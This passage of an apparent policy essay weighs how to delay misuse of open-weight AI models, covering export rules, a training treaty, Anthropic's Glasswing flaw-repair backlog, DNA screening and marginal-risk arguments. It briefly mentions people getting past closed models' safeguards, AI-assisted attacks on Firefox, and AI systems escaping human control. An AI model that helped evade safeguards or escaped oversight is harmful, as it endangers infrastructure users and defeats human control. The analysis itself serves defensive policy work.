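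Security also doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists among several policies that depend on compute, exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

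A newer American rule covers weights less directly. Astral Codex Ten reports that since January 2026, chip makers have had to certify that certain customers will not disclose weights trained on their chips without informing the US government. The rule may give officials some warning, but it covers only models trained on those chips.

Even perfect secrecy works only until someone else trains a similar model. Open-weight models are three to eight months behind the frontier, so better security alone might keep a dangerous capability from the public for less than a year. Adding a treaty that prevented rivals from training their own version could keep it from the public for much longer.

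### Running a model that is already public

Most users of the largest open-weight models rely on hosting companies because they don't own the necessary hardware. A government could require these companies to check who their customers are, watch for attacks and warn each other about banned customers. Their current safeguards are far from adequate, since no provider's safeguards stopped Epoch AI from using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Customers could also move to hosts in other countries. Astral Codex Ten predicts that an American ban on hosting Chinese models would achieve little.

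Running such a model privately is still expensive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights alone fill 18 of them, which would cost about $560,000 at the price that Scher and colleagues give. The 16 chips their limit allows would be slightly too few. But Nvidia's H200 has about the same speed and 141 gigabytes of memory. If inspectors counted only speed, somebody could legally own 16 H200s and run the model with plenty of memory to spare. A user could also keep most of the weights in cheaper ordinary memory and accept much slower answers.

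These hardware limits are weakening quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of AI output falls about 40-fold each year. Some of that fall comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer weights, so a ban on training would slow it but not stop it. A limit on hardware might therefore keep small criminal groups from running a dangerous model for a year or two, but a government or large company could run it from the start.

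### Chinese and American measures on open weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, so Beijing's decisions are especially important. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

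The exemption makes sense because officials cannot use a licence to recall weights that people have already downloaded. Whether the rules would stop the next dangerous release depends on how officials use the licensing system. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, but also said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

American proposals have concentrated on who uses Chinese models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called the spread of these models among American companies a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The ban might protect agencies from a faulty or compromised model, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading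 a Chinese model, and more American open-weight models could give attackers more choice. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative, so Washington also has a commercial reason to promote open weights.

Plan A would stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten argues that a Chinese ban of this kind would work, because only a few companies can afford to make such models. The loss from a ban might also be smaller than it seems. Recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and if a frontier model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may stop giving their models away anyway.

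The plan would leave existing open-weight models alone while publishing every new training method. One critic on the AI Futures Project thread objects that people could use those methods to make old public weights dangerously capable. This is a serious weakness, given how much Moonshot improved Kimi K3 without a new base model. A group would still need enough chips for the extra training, so the main danger is methods that need only a few chips. Regulators could keep those methods secret, but they would first have to recognise them.

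### What governments would have to accept

Preventing dangerous training has the best prospects of the three aims, because few companies design advanced chips and few factories make them. If methods kept improving at recent rates, a treaty limiting training to 10^24 FLOP could delay a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP by roughly three to four years. The treaty could delay it by a decade only if it also slowed research considerably or kept reducing the number of chips that people may hold without inspection. The treaty would also have to begin before anyone had trained the dangerous model.

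Such agreements would be politically difficult to reach. Scher and colleagues say that the will for their treaty does not yet exist, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the team that proposed Plan A gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* relays the objection that China would reject a deal that made American superiority permanent, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Another critique, *AI 2040*, calls the plan half a deal because it lacks procedures for making decisions. Those procedures matter because two governments that can see all of each other's chips may still disagree about whether the next model is safe.

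Recent American policy has made the counting harder. The think tank IFP reports that a January 2026 rule allows case-by-case sales of H200 chips to China, and that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as one company of OpenAI's size has. Legal sales do, however, leave better records than smuggling.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects the American rules to slow Chinese developers too, because they rely heavily on American progress. This could gain some time without a treaty.

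An agreement to keep the most dangerous weights private would require less, because neither country would have to give up the race. Both also have reason to fear a terrorist with a pathogen or a criminal gang that can shut down hospitals. Each government could start with its own developers, without waiting for inspectors to count every chip. Limiting the use of weights that are already public would require every country with a sizeable hosting industry to take part. Even then, the limits would do little against biological weapons, though they could make large cyberattacks slower and more expensive while defenders repaired their systems.

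## What can be done with the time that restraint buys?

Restraint, stronger security and treaties can all delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but the value of the delay depends on how people use the time. In software, early access to a strong model gave defenders a head start of just under five months, and they found flaws far faster than anyone could check and repair them. Biological defences take longer to build. For example, the first mandatory American checks on DNA orders won't fully apply until October 2027.

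### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards. She agrees that terrorists will attempt attacks and that a single one could kill thousands or millions. But she thinks indefinite containment would fail because the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year.

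She compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even in the real world, where enriched uranium is a bottleneck, nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

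Toner still supports delay. The buffer starts when people can clearly see a capability coming and ends when it is widely available, so better forecasts make it start earlier and later releases make it end later. With a good forecast, the buffer can be longer than the three to eight months by which open-weight models trail the frontier.

The time that restraint buys can also be shorter than expected. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, as Moonshot's further training did with Kimi K3. She also doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

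### Avoid, defend, recover

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), divides the path to disaster into steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restraint acts on the first two steps, while adaptation assumes the capability exists and has spread, and acts on the later steps. The biological examples in the table apply this scheme to measures that Toner suggests.

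| Kind of measure | Aim | Against a cyberattack on infrastructure | Against a biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | make the harmful use harder or riskier | prosecute attackers across borders | screen DNA orders |
| Defend | stop the use from causing the first harm, or limit that harm | find and repair flaws, share warnings | detect outbreaks early, stockpile protective equipment |
| Recover | limit the damage that follows | backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | produce vaccines and treatments quickly |

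Bernardi and colleagues want governments and companies to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. Any of these steps can take too long. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. One recommendation is to give defenders the best models before similar ones spread, which is roughly what Anthropic did in 2026.

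### Glasswing and the repair backlog

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

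Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows that few of the possible flaws had been fixed by 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check | 5,087 |
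| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in its critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the lower count includes only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts every fix that maintainers have released. Both counts leave out repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products, so they understate what the programme achieved. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of its harsh tone.

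There is a backlog by either count. Maintainers had fixed at most one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Between early September and early November, the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000, while the ledger gained 15 fixes. The number of duplicates rose from two to about 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a flaw stays in the backlog, the more likely somebody else is to find it, and that person could be an attacker.

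### What slows repair

The first obstacle is checking the flaws. Even if the outside firms did all their checking so far in the seven months after the launch, they would need about two and a half more years at that pace to check the flaws that nobody has yet checked or reported. They start with the most serious flaws, so those should be checked sooner.

In October Anthropic began offering to send unchecked reports straight to projects that ask for them. This saves time but gives volunteers more work, and Anthropic acknowledges on its *OSS Scanner* page that many projects are already overwhelmed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of the reports he received this way. He rejected 19, and the other six were real but minor. By contrast, the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, so a maintainer who receives unchecked reports may face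 many more false alarms.

Somebody then has to write a fix. In the programme's early months, this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. AI can help, but *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that two strong models rarely produced a complete fix for six difficult flaws. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code or changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and most flaws are simpler than those six.

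Users also have to install the fix. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). A Verizon study covered by CyberScoop found a shorter median of 43 days, but also that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on an official list of exploited ones, down from 38% a year earlier. Attackers are much faster, with 71% of exploitation beginning within a week of disclosure, according to the security firm Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

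Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about 140 days after Glasswing began. Writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes 87 days, which leaves about 40 days to find, check and report the flaw. Defenders could meet this schedule for a flaw that they found immediately and treated as urgent, but half of the affected organisations would still be exposed at the end of it. Defenders could not meet it for thousands of flaws that all need the same few experts.

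The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that attackers concentrate on a small share of flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Perhaps most of the 442 were of little use to attackers, or defenders repaired them in time. The small number of past attacks is also weak evidence of what attackers will do as strong models become cheaper to run.

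More money for checking and maintenance would make future delays more useful. Companies that used one of Anthropic's publicly available models on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't depend on volunteers. Other measures protect systems that won't be fixed in time. Requiring a second proof of identity at login can stop an attacker with a stolen password, and a hospital with backup power can keep treating patients while engineers restore the grid.

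### Biological preparation

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs synthetic DNA, so DNA suppliers can block some attacks. On 5 November 2026 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that these checks, which used to be voluntary, will become mandatory in stages over 340 days.

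The policy leaves large gaps. It does not cover privately funded buyers, other countries or machines already in laboratories, and it exempts the shortest sequences. NIST has to enforce it without a guaranteed budget. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that Congress could extend the rules to all American customers and already has a draft text. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt the checks to keep their American customers.

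Campaigners for screening expect the work to take years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio say that by 2030 they want over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

By Toner's reckoning, the buffer for known pathogens had begun by February 2025, when OpenAI wrote that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create them. If so, the American rules will take full effect more than two and a half years into the buffer. OpenAI's warning may have been early, since novices in the Active Site laboratory trial gained no clear advantage from models released later in 2025. But acting on a false alarm would waste relatively little effort, because most of these preparations also protect people from natural outbreaks.

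Even the unusually fast development of Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by results from a full-scale trial. A year after that, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An outbreak that doubled every week would still grow about 16,000-fold in those 14 weeks.

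People therefore need protection that works before a vaccine exists. Reusable respirators protect the wearer against almost any airborne pathogen, and governments can stockpile them years in advance. In early 2020, many hospitals ran so short of disposable masks that staff had to reuse them.

Early detection also gains time. The United States has run a national programme to monitor wastewater for disease since 2020, but such programmes mostly look for pathogens that laboratories already know. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar one but costs more. Unlike a list of software flaws, a stock of respirators does not go out of date when a better AI model appears, so stockpiling can begin without an accurate forecast of AI progress.

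### The case for open weights

The need to prepare is also a reason to publish weights. Glasswing started with about 50 partners, but many more organisations run software that attackers might target. With an open-weight model, a small hospital or water company can search its own systems without asking permission or sending private code to another business. A government also can't take the model away, as one did when it made Anthropic suspend two models in summer 2026.

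Researchers benefit too, because they can test a model without depending on its developer for access. Bernardi and colleagues add that open development stimulates innovation, limits the market power of a few companies and spreads decisions about AI among more people. The alternative could require governments to monitor many computers and researchers for years, and they could abuse that power.

Supporters also say that critics wrongly treat closed models as safe when comparing them with open-weight ones. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) includes an essay by Florian Brand arguing that people regularly get past the safeguards of closed models and cause real harm, while the feared harms from open weights remain hypothetical. The autumn's cyberattacks partly support this, since attackers used illicitly resold access to commercial models as well as cheap open ones.

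Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask how much risk open models add to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines:

marginal risk = risk with open models − risk without them

An analyst first describes a specific threat, then the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to several kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not measured the added risk. The method is a good way to avoid treating every alarming chatbot answer as a new danger.

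### When small additions accumulate

Developers often apply the idea to one release at a time and compare their model with the latest public ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Reflection AI did with Beam. This can hide the gradual rise in risk that OpenAI's researchers warned about.

If each new open-weight model raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the previous model, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 12 releases the chance has roughly tripled (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). The problem is that the baseline moves with every release. Kapoor and colleagues' method partly avoids this by starting from the risk without any open models, but a baseline that includes closed models still rises as they improve.

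A developer can often rightly reply that holding back one model achieves little if similar weights are already public. But releasing it would also bring little benefit, because defenders who already have a similar model gain little from another.

Comparing a model with its latest rival can therefore help a developer decide about that model, but it is a poor guide for a government deciding whether to allow the whole series. The government could measure how much the total help that public models give an attacker has grown since a fixed starting date, and compare that help with current defences. For biology, it would need to know how many DNA suppliers screen their orders and whether hospitals have enough respirators, as well as how the newest model differs from the last.
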